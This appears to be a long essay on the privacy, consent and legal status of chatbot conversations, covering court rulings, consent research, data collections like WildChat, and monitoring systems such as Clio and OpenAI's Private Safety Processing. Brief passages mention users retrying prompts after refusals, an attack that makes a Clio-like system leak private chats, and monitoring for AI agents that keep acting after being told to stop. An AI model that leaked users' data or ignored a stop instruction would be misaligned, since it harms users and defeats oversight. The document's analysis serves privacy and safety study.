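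In November 2025 the *Washington Post* published an analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared and the Internet Archive had preserved. The reporters wanted to know what people use the chatbot for and how it responds, which few outsiders could learn any other way. They found more than 550 email addresses and 76 phone numbers in the conversations.

That analysis met the access test, since anyone could have opened the same pages. The public had a strong interest in the results, because it otherwise depends on what providers choose to publish about their own products. Counting topics across 47,000 conversations therefore seems defensible. Quoting one person's confession would need more justification than the fact that a link to it exists, and the four conditions that Kosinski and colleagues set for research without consent would rule it out, since they bar even snippets of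 text. A user also cannot make information public on someone else's behalf, so if the conversation about the brother ended up in the archive, the brother himself would have made nothing public.

ShareGPT, a browser extension that let people save a ChatGPT conversation as a public page, raised similar problems earlier. People often used it to show off an amusing reply. In March 2023 a team mostly from American universities released Vicuna, a chatbot it had trained on about 70,000 of these conversations. ShareGPT then closed the public listing people had used to collect them. The Vicuna team did not release its data set, but other scraped copies kept circulating among developers.

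The people who used ShareGPT had clearly chosen to show a conversation to others, so the case for calling the pages public is stronger than for the indexed ChatGPT links. But they had not chosen to supply training data. WildChat, a later collection of chatbot conversations, avoided this problem by asking users to agree to publication in return for free access. Closing the ShareGPT listing also exposed a weakness in the access test, which doesn't settle whether people who copied a conversation while it was public in March could go on using it once it was unavailable in May.

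### Whether a chat is public to its provider

A provider lawfully has a user's conversation even if the user never shares a link to it, but this doesn't make the chat public, because "public" describes what people in general may see. A bank lawfully sees its customers' payments and a hospital sees its patients' scans, yet both are still private information that an organisation holds for a purpose.

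Contextual integrity is more useful here because it allows a provider to be a proper recipient for some purposes but not others. The user who asks about the brother sends the text so that the system can answer. Storing it in the chat history clearly fits that purpose. Scanning it for signs of fraud may fit too, if users know about the scanning and broadly accept it, as people accept a bank's checks for stolen cards. An employee who reads the text out of curiosity breaks the norm, even with permission to open the file. Passing it to the police changes both who receives it and the terms on which it is shared. So the provider may well have a good justification for screening, but it can't rely on the one used for research on public posts.

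The third-party doctrine used by American courts comes close to the idea of "public to the provider". Under it, people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else, so the police can obtain it without a search warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) suggested that the protection of chat histories held by AI companies might depend largely on the limits of that doctrine. Several rulings this year have addressed this question or closely related ones, and some headlines made them sound broader than they were.

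### Not privileged is not the same as public

In November 2025 FBI agents arrested Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and searched his home. They seized about thirty-one documents recording his exchanges with Claude. Heppner had used the chatbot to work through possible defences after learning that he was a target of the investigation, and he later shared the results with his lawyers. He argued that attorney-client privilege protected the documents from the prosecutors.

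In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim that Heppner's conversations with Claude were privileged. Privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and Claude is not a lawyer. That was enough to defeat the claim, but Rakoff also held that the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collects what they type and what Claude answers, uses it for training, and may disclose it to third parties, including government authorities. Heppner therefore could not reasonably expect confidentiality.

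The case doesn't support treating chats with Claude as public. The agents found the documents under a search warrant, which nobody needs for a public web page. While the privilege claim was pending, the government agreed to set them aside unread. Rakoff also allowed that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, in which case privilege could have applied. The chats would still have been on the same company's servers under the same policy, and if that had made them public, a lawyer's instruction could hardly have made them privileged.

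Privilege is also an unusually strong protection. Courts construe it narrowly because it keeps from them relevant evidence they would otherwise be entitled to. A letter to a sister or a private diary normally isn't privileged either.

On February 10, the day Rakoff first announced his decision, a federal court in Michigan ruled the opposite way on a related protection. The International Bar Association's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split* describes the case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a woman without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her civil suit. The court held that her queries and the answers were work product (material that a party prepares for litigation). According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, the court reasoned that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so using one did not waive the protection. The cases differ in that Heppner had lawyers and faced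 criminal charges. But the judges also seem to have viewed the provider differently, with Rakoff treating it as an outsider who receives everything the user types and the Michigan court treating it as the maker of a writing tool.

In the copyright litigation, Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to produce the 20 million conversations on January 5, 2026, over OpenAI's objection. He gave the users' privacy less weight than that of people whose phone calls the government had secretly recorded, because the users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*.

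*OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the court, though it gave the users' privacy interests less weight, called them "sincere" and relied on three safeguards: the sample was a small fraction of the tens of billions of stored logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the plaintiffs could use the logs. A court has no reason to put a protective order on material that anyone can read. In March, a magistrate judge in the same litigation ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

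Individual users' chats also appear in court cases. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* review that found them in 12 public cases over two years. In one, a teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms contributed to social media addiction and mental health problems. The defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history through the lawsuit, including a conversation in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. They could not have looked up these chats beforehand.

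In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 29, 2026), the US Supreme Court made the broadest statement on material that people leave with technology companies. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, the police had a warrant that required Google to hand over the location records of phones near the building. The government argued that it needed no warrant because users had authorised Google to collect the data. The court disagreed and held that obtaining the records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. It reasoned that the user had not shared the information in the normal sense of wanting somebody else to see it, because simply using the services on a phone exposes that information to Google.

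The court also compared the records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A chat history seems to belong on that list. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, call it the purest example of what the court described, but they warn that *Chatrie* is a decision about location and doesn't by itself protect the content of a prompt. For that protection they rely on *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court ruling that the government needs a warrant for emails held by a provider. Neither the Supreme Court nor the federal appeals court for the Florida lawyers' region has decided the question for chatbots. Investigators have been getting warrants anyway, and in June a Manhattan judge refused to block one for a fraud defendant's ChatGPT records.

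*Chatrie* is hard to reconcile with the New York judges' emphasis on voluntary disclosure. They treated typing into a chatbot as a choice to disclose, while the Supreme Court examined the conditions under which people had agreed to share their data. Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn on location tracking and warned some of them that their devices would not work correctly without it, but it didn't tell them in the prompt how often it would record their position or that the police might get the records. However, the ruling restrains only the government. A provider that screens its users' conversations on its own initiative is not conducting a Fourth Amendment search, and it relies for permission on the policy that users accepted when they signed up.

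## Consent through terms of service, notice and opt-in

Every chatbot account holder has accepted a policy that mentions monitoring, but informed consent in research ethics requires much more than accepting a policy.

### What consent requires

The Belmont Report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It also says that researchers should tell people they may withdraw at any time. Since a provider can keep a conversation for years, withdrawal should be considered separately.

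| Element | In a research study | In misuse monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The researcher explains the purpose, the procedure and the risks. | The provider explains that software checks conversations, when a person may read them and what may follow. |
| Understanding | The researcher puts this in a form the person can take in. | Users know it when they type, and have not merely had a link to it. |
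| Free choice | Refusing costs the person nothing they are otherwise entitled to. | Users can decline the screening and keep the chatbot, or find a comparable one without it. |
| Withdrawal | The person can stop at any time. | Users can end the screening and have the provider delete what it kept. |

The Belmont commission let researchers withhold some details when full disclosure would ruin a study, provided that they hid no risks that were more than minimal and debriefed participants afterwards when appropriate. A chatbot provider has a similar reason to keep secret what triggers a flag, since publishing it would help scammers avoid being flagged. But this doesn't justify hiding the screening itself, or the chance that a flag will lead to a stranger reading the conversation or to a call to the police, because those risks are more than minimal for the user.

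### Facebook's altered news feeds

A well-known experiment on Facebook users relied on the same kind of acceptance. For a week in January 2012, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread through text alone. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. One group of users had some of their friends' positive posts hidden, and another had some of their friends' negative posts hidden. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word in every thousand words. The other group wrote slightly more positive words.

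Kramer and his co-authors wrote that their study was consistent with Facebook's data use policy, and that all users had given informed consent by accepting that policy when they opened an account. They added that software had done the counting, so no researcher saw any text.

The claim fails on disclosure, and therefore on the other three elements. Kashmir Hill reported in *Forbes* that the policy in force that January didn't mention research. Facebook added the word in May, four months after the experiment. Even from the later wording, users couldn't have learned that someone might adjust the mood of their feeds, and people can't understand, refuse or leave an experiment they don't know about.

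The journal, *PNAS*, soon published an expression of concern. Its editor explained that Cornell University, where two of the three researchers had worked, had decided the study fell outside its ethics board's authority because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. As a private company, Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. The editor still worried that the company's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

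The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and several colleagues defended the experiment in *Nature*, arguing that the outcry would teach companies to run such tests in secret. They pointed out that Facebook adjusts its feed all the time without asking anyone, and that an ethics board could properly have approved the study without full consent. It does seem odd to demand more from a company that measures its product's effects and publishes them than from one that changes its product and says nothing. But their argument only supports sometimes proceeding without consent. It doesn't show that the users had consented, which is what a chatbot provider claims about its own users when it relies on its terms of service.

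### Who reads the terms

Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for NameDrop, a social network they had invented. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, they report that 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. The policy would have taken about half an hour to read at normal speed, but those who opened it spent 73 seconds on average. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and students spent an average of 51 seconds on them.

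The terms contained two trick clauses, one stating that NameDrop would pass users' data to the National Security Agency and employers, and the other requiring users to give up their first-born child as payment. About 98% of the students missed these clauses, and 93% accepted the terms.

These students were joining a site they had no particular reason to distrust. Someone about to type a medical history into a chatbot may read the terms more carefully, but they would have to be far more careful for their acceptance to show that they understood them. People also have an understandable reason to skip these documents. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American who read the privacy policy of every website they visited would spend about 200 hours a year doing so.

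Privacy policies leave gaps even for a diligent reader. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some kept chats indefinitely. The findings about training are uncertain because the policies often omitted the details needed to confirm them.

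Their subject was training, and companies have since revised their policies. But users learn about misuse monitoring from the same sort of documents, which also omit important details, such as how many flagged conversations OpenAI's staff read.

Users who object are free to go elsewhere, though the other large providers have similar terms. A person with a free account can only accept the terms or leave, unlike the banks that objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule. Users can withdraw consent only partially at best, given how long Anthropic may keep flagged text. A court order can also suspend their ability to withdraw, as happened to ChatGPT users in the copyright litigation. OpenAI says it fought the demand and restored users' ability to delete their conversations, but users had no say while the order lasted.

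Courts may hold people to a policy whether or not they read it, as Judge Rakoff did in the Heppner case. Such a ruling determines what a defendant can claim in court, but it is not evidence that the defendant understood the policy or had a real chance to refuse it.

### Telling people without asking them

A provider might stop claiming that its users consented and say only that it informed them. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference such notice makes. They showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which somebody shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations with an outside recipient. Survey software randomly varied seven details: who received the conversations, in which country, for what purpose, which conversations they were, whether the user had been informed or asked, whether the data were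 anonymous, and whether personal details had been removed.

Participants rated each use from 0 to 100 for how appropriate it was and how much it would concern them, giving 9,000 ratings on each scale. Appropriateness averaged 37.6, well below the neutral 50, and concern averaged 67.3. Varying the details changed the average appropriateness rating by only a few points.

| Change in the scenario | Effect on appropriateness, in points |
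|---|---|
| User not informed, compared with asked for consent | −4.15 |
| User informed, compared with asked for consent | −0.37 (no detectable difference) |
| Personal details left in, compared with removed | −2.03 |
| Data not anonymised, compared with anonymised | −1.36 |
| Purpose is fighting terrorism, compared with improving users' experience | −1.41 (no detectable difference) |
| Purpose is studying AI's risks to society, compared with improving users' experience | +0.41 (no detectable difference) |

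The comparison between informing and asking matters most for providers. By the usual calculation from the estimate and its standard error, any real difference is probably smaller than two points. (The published table prints a t statistic of −5.42 for this comparison, which would make it a strong effect, but the other figures in the row imply about −0.5. The table also repeats two of its figures for recipients in the rows for countries, so the country results are best set aside.)

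Asking users for consent did not achieve much either, so it would be a mistake for a provider to conclude from this that telling people is as good as asking them. Even with consent requested, anonymous data and personal details removed, the model behind the table estimates a score of about 41. The wording may explain part of this, because the scenarios said that the user was asked for consent but not what the user answered. Participants who imagined saying no would be unlikely to approve of what happened next.

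The finding about purpose is more surprising. Tran and colleagues expected some purposes and recipients to win more approval than others, but found no sign that users made an exception for fighting terrorism or for university research. They suggest that people may object to sharing for any reason, or may care about distinctions that the scenarios didn't capture. The study's design could also explain the result. Because the scenarios combined details at random, one could describe a charitable foundation in China that wanted someone's relationship advice in order to fight terrorism, and a participant might reasonably ignore the stated purpose. People who judge 30 scenarios in a row may also start giving similar answers to all of them. Each purpose appeared in only about an eighth of the scenarios, so those estimates are less precise than the ones for consent. Still, the data make it unlikely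 that mentioning terrorism raised approval by much more than a point.

None of the scenarios described a provider checking its own service for misuse. In Nissenbaum's theory, a change of recipient is often what breaches privacy. Sending conversations to an insurance company changes the recipient, while automated screening keeps them within the service. Another part of the survey suggests that people care about where their conversations go. Participants were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their past chats to give more personal answers (62.9 out of 100), but unwilling to have the chats used to improve content moderation on their social media (32.6).

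In 2019 the Pew Research Center asked Americans about social media companies monitoring users' posts for signs of depression so they could connect people at risk of self-harm with counselling. More than four in ten called this unacceptable, and about a quarter called it acceptable. In the same survey, roughly half accepted the government collecting data on all Americans to assess who might be a terrorist threat. So purpose may matter to people when they are asked about one practice at a time. But the poll predates ChatGPT by three years, and social media posts, unlike chatbot conversations, usually already have an audience. A useful survey of chatbot users would ask separately about software that screens every conversation, staff who read the flagged ones, and reports to the police, because people may well accept the first and object to the last.

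### Asking first

Users were asked for consent in two collections of chatbot conversations. For one of them, WildChat, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI offered free chatbots, powered by OpenAI's models, on the website Hugging Face. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026), which studied the first release of more than a million conversations, describes two requests for consent before a user could start. The clearer one read: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared."

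This notice discloses far better than a privacy policy does, because it is one sentence about one use and users saw it just before they typed. It is less certain that they understood it. Gupta and colleagues wonder how many people read the agreement or grasped what it implied, and some users still entered sensitive personal information. Automated filters removed part of it, later studies found more, and the creators then cleaned the data again.

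Most people could easily refuse, since they could close the page and use ChatGPT directly. But Gupta and colleagues suggest that some users may have had low incomes or lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and that free access was a stronger inducement for them. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) report in *The Garden of Forking Prompts* that the creators redact conversations if a user later asks, and that the latest version leaves out some people who did. However, nobody can recall the copies that others downloaded earlier.

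Consent also covers less each time someone reuses the data. Neither team sought an ethics board's approval. One reasoned that the conversations were already public, and the other that users had no reasonable expectation of privacy. Deshmukh and colleagues then linked chats from different internet addresses when they suspected that the same user had written them, which the sentence in the pop-up doesn't mention. They were careful to paraphrase their examples and did not try to identify anyone. But the users had agreed to publication, and once the chats were public, later researchers could fall back on the public-domain rule.

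For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked people for their past conversations. European law gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The team recruited 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and Europe through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. The participants requested their histories from OpenAI and donated them. They received $5 for the conversations and a few dollars more for a survey and optional extras. The collection contains about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026.

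This data donation study meets the four elements better than anything else here. The researchers explained the risks, obtained explicit consent, left out the file with names and phone numbers, and promised to delete all the data within three years of the project's end. An ethics board approved the plan. Understanding is again the weak point, because the average donor gave about 460 conversations and could hardly have reread them all.

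Donation also avoids reactivity, the change in people's behavior when they know they are being observed, because donors had typed their chats before they heard of the study. Karnam and colleagues think reactivity may have affected WildChat, whose users knew from the start that others would see their chats. The heaviest WildChat users averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6 for the donors. Some of that gap may come from differences between the services, and people who agree to sell three years of chats are probably not typical either. But the claim that consent is unrealistic looks weak for research of this kind.

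### Why opting in doesn't work for detection

A study of how people use ChatGPT can still be valid with a low response rate if those who agree are reasonably similar to those who refuse, but misuse monitoring looks for the people with the most reason to refuse. Suppose that a chatbot has a million users, 200 of whom run scams, and that 30% of ordinary users and 5% of scammers volunteer for screening. The 30% figure is the share that offered their Facebook profiles to Kosinski's myPersonality project. The provider would screen about 300,000 people and reach ten scammers. With additional honest volunteers, it would read more innocent conversations and find no more fraud.

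Some people do misbehave after agreeing to be watched. Deshmukh and colleagues found that in WildChat, whose users had all agreed to publication of their conversations, the models refused about 23% of sexually explicit story prompts. After a model refused a prompt on a sensitive subject, the user's next prompt repeated the same text 17% of the time. But these users had no account to lose, and the team suggests that some may have used the site because it masked their identities. By contrast, a fraudster who volunteered a named account for screening would probably be banned.

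Opting in could still help people who benefit from being monitored. A parent might want alerts about a teenager's distress, and a company might want to know that someone has stolen an employee's login. In these cases the monitoring protects the person who agrees to it. For fraud and planned violence, the provider has to screen people whether or not they would agree, or make agreement a condition of using the service. Airports do the latter when they search passengers' bags. Passengers know about the search and can choose not to fly, but few would say they consented to it the way a patient consents to a drug trial.

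### People who never used the chatbot

Someone asked ChatGPT how to word a message to their brother, who has a drinking problem. The brother has not accepted any terms or seen any notice, and a pop-up could not reach him because he is not the one using the chatbot. If his sibling donated the conversation to researchers, the data set would include information about him too.

Research ethics faced the problem of participants disclosing information about other people well before chatbots. In 1999 a father complained about a questionnaire that Virginia Commonwealth University had sent to his adult daughter for a study of twins. It asked about her relatives' health, including whether her father had suffered from depression. Federal regulators found that the university's ethics board should have considered whether the relatives were research subjects too. They could be, because the Common Rule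 defines a subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information, whoever supplies it.

When third parties haven't consented, researchers usually record less about them or have a board decide that the risk to them is small enough. European data protection law is similarly flexible. It requires an organisation to inform people whose data it got from somebody else, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. To notify a brother whom a user had discussed with a chatbot, the provider would have to work out who he was, and would then be revealing a private conversation to the person it was about.

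His interests can count for monitoring as much as against it. If the message were a threat instead of an apology, he would be the person in danger and would presumably want someone to notice. But he has not consented in either case, so improving the sign-up page cannot settle whether a provider may monitor messages that involve him.

### Project Lily

In September 2026, Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors rated the chatbot's replies so that OpenAI could improve them, for instance by making the model less likely to flatter people. The review was not misuse monitoring, and most of the users had presumably done nothing to attract attention.

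No one disputes that contractors could see whole conversations but not usernames. OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that reviewers could see a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user, which sometimes included earlier uses and where they might live. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, for users who have the relevant setting switched on.

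It is harder to establish what users had agreed to. Cox asked OpenAI where it tells people that humans may read their chats. The company didn't answer before publication, and afterwards pointed to a help page. So there was some disclosure, but in a place where few people would look. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

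Within days, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that strangers reviewed millions of private chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The number of chats and the lack of consent are the plaintiffs' claims, and the leaked documents don't prove either. A second proposed class action, described in Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*, makes a related allegation about training on the conversations of millions of young users.

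Even on OpenAI's account, the case shows how agreement to one use can stretch to cover another. A person who lets a company use their chats to improve its models probably pictures software learning from text. But the company also counts it as improving the model when a contractor reads the exchange about the brother and marks the reply out of ten. A policy's wording can cover both uses, though many people would accept only the first.

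The use of safety data can expand in the same way. Anthropic's 2025 privacy policy allowed it to train safety models on flagged conversations even if the user had declined training. There is a good reason for this, since classifiers learn from real examples of misuse, but a mistaken flag can then override a choice the user actually made.

Hiding usernames doesn't remove the duty to inform people. As Constantin explains, the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that an organisation must tell people who will receive their data when it collects that data, whether or not the recipient could identify them.

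### What realistic consent could look like

A provider can put a question to every user, as Anthropic has done. In August 2025 it began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats, using a pop-up they had to answer by a deadline to keep using Claude. Critics noticed that the switch allowing this was already set to "on" and looked less prominent than the button for accepting the new terms. The pop-up would have been a fair way to ask if the switch had been set to "off".

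Misuse monitoring would need layered notice. A new user might first see two or three sentences saying that software checks conversations for signs of serious harm, that trained staff may read the ones it flags, and that in an emergency the company may contact the police. A second page would give the retention periods and the kinds of harm the software looks for, and the full policy would come last. The short version should include whatever would most surprise people, which here is that staff may read their conversations and that the company may contact the police.

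Shorter notices do not solve the problem. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested simplified privacy notices and warning labels on people who were about to answer intimate questions about their sexual behaviour. They report that neither did much to improve understanding or change what people were willing to reveal. Nissenbaum has described a related difficulty, which is that a notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter. Two sentences about the police may be easier to absorb than a summary of a whole data policy, but a provider should test that on its own users and publish the result.

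A user who accepted the terms in 2023 has probably forgotten them by the time they write to the chatbot about a failing marriage, so reminders would help. The provider could repeat the short notice once or twice a year, and whenever it adds a new use for the data. The Belmont commission expected researchers to debrief subjects after incomplete disclosure. The provider could similarly tell users when an employee has read their conversation and found nothing wrong. It could reasonably delay this while an investigation is open. At present, these users may never learn of the review, though they have the strongest grounds for complaint.

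Free choice needs alternatives that ordinary people can use. Training and human rating of replies should each have their own switch, separate from safety screening, so that people can refuse one without refusing the others. A consumer version of zero data retention would give people some choice about the screening itself, though a provider might limit it to less capable models because it couldn't detect patterns across conversations it hadn't kept. People can also run a freely downloadable model on their own computer, where no provider reads their conversations, and Tran and colleagues note that organisations in medicine and journalism have turned to open models for this reason. But this takes some skill and decent hardware, and these models are usually weaker than the leading chatbots. For everyone else, screening is a condition of use, and a provider would do better to say so than to call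 it consent.

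## Analysing conversations without people reading them

Providers also defend screening users who never agreed to it by saying that no person reads their conversations. Software analyses them, and staff see only totals or a warning. Internet researchers make a similar argument about data from which they have removed names. If the argument is sound, providers don't need consent, because their staff learn nothing about any particular person.

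### Search logs without names

US research rules are lenient about de-identified data. The Common Rule covers information about living people only if it is identifiable, meaning that the researcher knows or can readily find out whose it is. A study of records without names or account numbers may therefore not count as human subjects research, and then nobody has to seek consent or a waiver. US health privacy law similarly lifts most restrictions on medical records once a hospital has deleted 18 kinds of identifier and knows of no other way to identify the patient. European law is stricter. It exempts anonymous data, but replacing a name with a code doesn't make the data anonymous to an organisation that can reverse the code. A chatbot provider can usually reverse it because it holds the account records.

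Replacing usernames with numbers may do little to protect people. In August 2006, AOL published about 20 million search queries for academic researchers, typed by some 650,000 customers over three months. It replaced each username with a number, which stayed the same across a person's queries so that researchers could follow their searches over time. Within days, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of the *New York Times* had traced No. 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, homes sold in a nearby subdivision, and several people called Arnold.

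The log that helped reporters identify Arnold was poor evidence of her health. She had searched for hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder, and a stranger might have concluded that she was ill, but she told the reporters that she often looked up her friends' conditions for them.

AOL apologised and withdrew the file, but copies still circulate. Users had typed their queries into a machine with no audience in mind, as people do with chatbot prompts. Chats usually reveal more than searches, because someone asking a chatbot how to write to an estranged brother will explain the quarrel, but might type only four words into a search engine. AOL also identified each user by a fixed number, which linked that person's searches together, as account records do in misuse monitoring.

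### How Clio turns chats into topics

AOL published what people had typed. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Anthropic in which Claude reads the conversations and analysts see only what groups of them are about.

Suppose one of the chats is the message to the brother. Clio first extracts "facets", such as the topic, the language and the number of turns. Software can count the turns, but a model has to work out the topic, and it is instructed to leave out private information. It might write that the user wants help contacting an estranged relative.

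Clio then converts this description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard method, k-means, sorts the embeddings into groups. It starts with *k* centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing.

Next, Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so one person's 500 chats about a rare disease would not become a topic. For each remaining cluster, a model examines sample conversations and writes a title and summary, again with instructions to exclude anything private. A model then removes clusters whose summaries still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues define "private" broadly enough to cover a village of 100 people or a business with 15.

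Finally, Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can go from "Writing assistance" down to "Assistance writing a dark comedy". The analyst can also colour a map of the clusters by another facet, such as how often Claude refused.

Web and mobile app development accounted for over 10% of a random sample of a million conversations from the Free and Pro plans. Automated analysis of 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Until recently, the cost of paying people to read private conversations limited how many a company could examine, but that limit has largely gone.

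### What the tests show

To test Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics in several languages. Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that its totals are roughly right, though chats written to fit a category are probably easier to classify than real ones.

The team scored how much private information remained after each stage of an analysis of 5,000 real Claude.ai conversations. The amount fell along the way, and none of the final clusters contained any. But analysts see the clusters, and 5,000 conversations produce far fewer of them. If *n* independent clusters all pass, statisticians can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above roughly 3/*n*. With 100 clusters, the rate could still be about 3%, and a large run produces thousands of clusters.

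Tamkin and colleagues use several layers of privacy protection because they found it difficult to apply formal privacy guarantees to written summaries. They don't claim that any single layer is perfect. Annamalai and colleagues have since reported in *Cliopatra* (2026) that an outsider could make a Clio-like system reveal private details from another person's chat.

The best-known formal guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a result. Take two data sets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. An analysis M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

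Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, adding someone's chats can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. If ε is 5, it can make a result about 148 times as likely, which is a weak guarantee.

Daogao Liu and colleagues, most of them at Google, applied this guarantee to chatbot conversations in *Urania* (2025). Their system adds random noise when it forms clusters and when it counts the keywords in each one. A model then writes the summary from the keywords alone. They also built a simplified version of Clio for comparison. When they tried to detect whether a particular conversation had been in the data, they did little better than guessing with Urania and slightly better with the Clio-like version. Stronger privacy settings made the summaries less detailed, but language models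 asked to judge the two systems' summaries often preferred Urania's.

A provider can study how people use its chatbot with a mathematical limit on what the results reveal. That limit doesn't stop the provider's software from reading every chat in the sample, or its staff from opening the originals by another route.

### From a topic back to an account

According to *Clio* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, Anthropic's safety staff can look for clusters of conversations that suggest a violation, such as one about misleading fundraising emails for political campaigns. They can then identify individual accounts for further review and take action. Anthropic limits this to staff with a legitimate safety need, and when it announced Clio, it did not let the system's output trigger enforcement automatically.

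The announcement describes three safety uses, the first of which is finding coordinated misuse. In September 2024 Clio helped staff find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Anthropic removed the accounts because their pattern of use broke the rules, although no single conversation did.

Staff have also used Clio to look for unexpected problems at risky moments, such as the release of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer and the months before the 2024 US election. For these safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio on some business traffic that it left out of its published research.

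The third use is checking Anthropic's other classifiers. Across clusters, Clio's concern ratings and those of the classifiers had a correlation of 0.71, so each accounted for about half of the variation in the other. Clio found violations in translation requests that the classifiers had missed, and it also found harmless chats that they had wrongly flagged. This use may spare some people an unjustified review, and it need not lead to action against anyone.

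The privacy case for Clio therefore applies to its totals but not to its use in enforcement. Counting someone's chat among coding questions poses little risk to them. But if the chat is placed in a suspicious cluster, an employee may examine the person's account, and the layers that kept their details out of the summary no longer protect that person.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result, but enforcement needs a result that depends on what one person did. Better mathematics can't remove this conflict. Suppose a system should flag a scammer's account 90% of the time and an honest one 1% of the time. Replacing an account's honest chats with fraudulent ones then makes a flag 90 times more likely. With δ at zero, e^ε must be at least 90, so ε must be at least about 4.5. Privacy researchers usually call privacy "strong" only when ε is about 1 or less.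 A more accurate detector would need an even higher ε.

### Private Safety Processing

In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing for business customers. The system singles out suspicious activity by a particular customer but, to protect privacy, is meant to do so without showing OpenAI's staff the text.

According to OpenAI's developer documentation, customers that want zero data retention with the new system must set up storage they control. OpenAI's automated systems then compare related requests and answers over time to look for people who repeatedly test the safeguards or coordinate across accounts, and for AI agents that carry on after being told to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says these systems discard the data after analysis and keep only narrowly defined signals about any abuse.

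When the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. OpenAI may use this information to decide whether to act against the customer, but its staff don't see the conversation. A customer that wants to appeal can send them the relevant material. It may therefore have to give up some of the privacy it was promised to show that a flag was wrong.

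In the second arrangement, Private Retention, the data are on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI can impose this on particular customers for particular models after written notice. It may keep flagged content and a sample of requests in encrypted logs for automated review, and it bars people from reading them unless the law requires it. In August, OpenAI had promised that customers would hold the keys to any content on its servers and that its staff would have no copy. The documentation on Private Retention mentions only that the logs are encrypted, and the exception for legal requirements seems to imply that somebody could open them.

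The usual exceptions to zero retention still apply, so staff can review images that may show child sexual abuse. They can also review flagged content from customers whose zero retention OpenAI has withdrawn because of severe risks. Consumer plans are excluded here too, so a person writing to a brother from a personal account gets none of the protections that a bank's marketing department may get in full.

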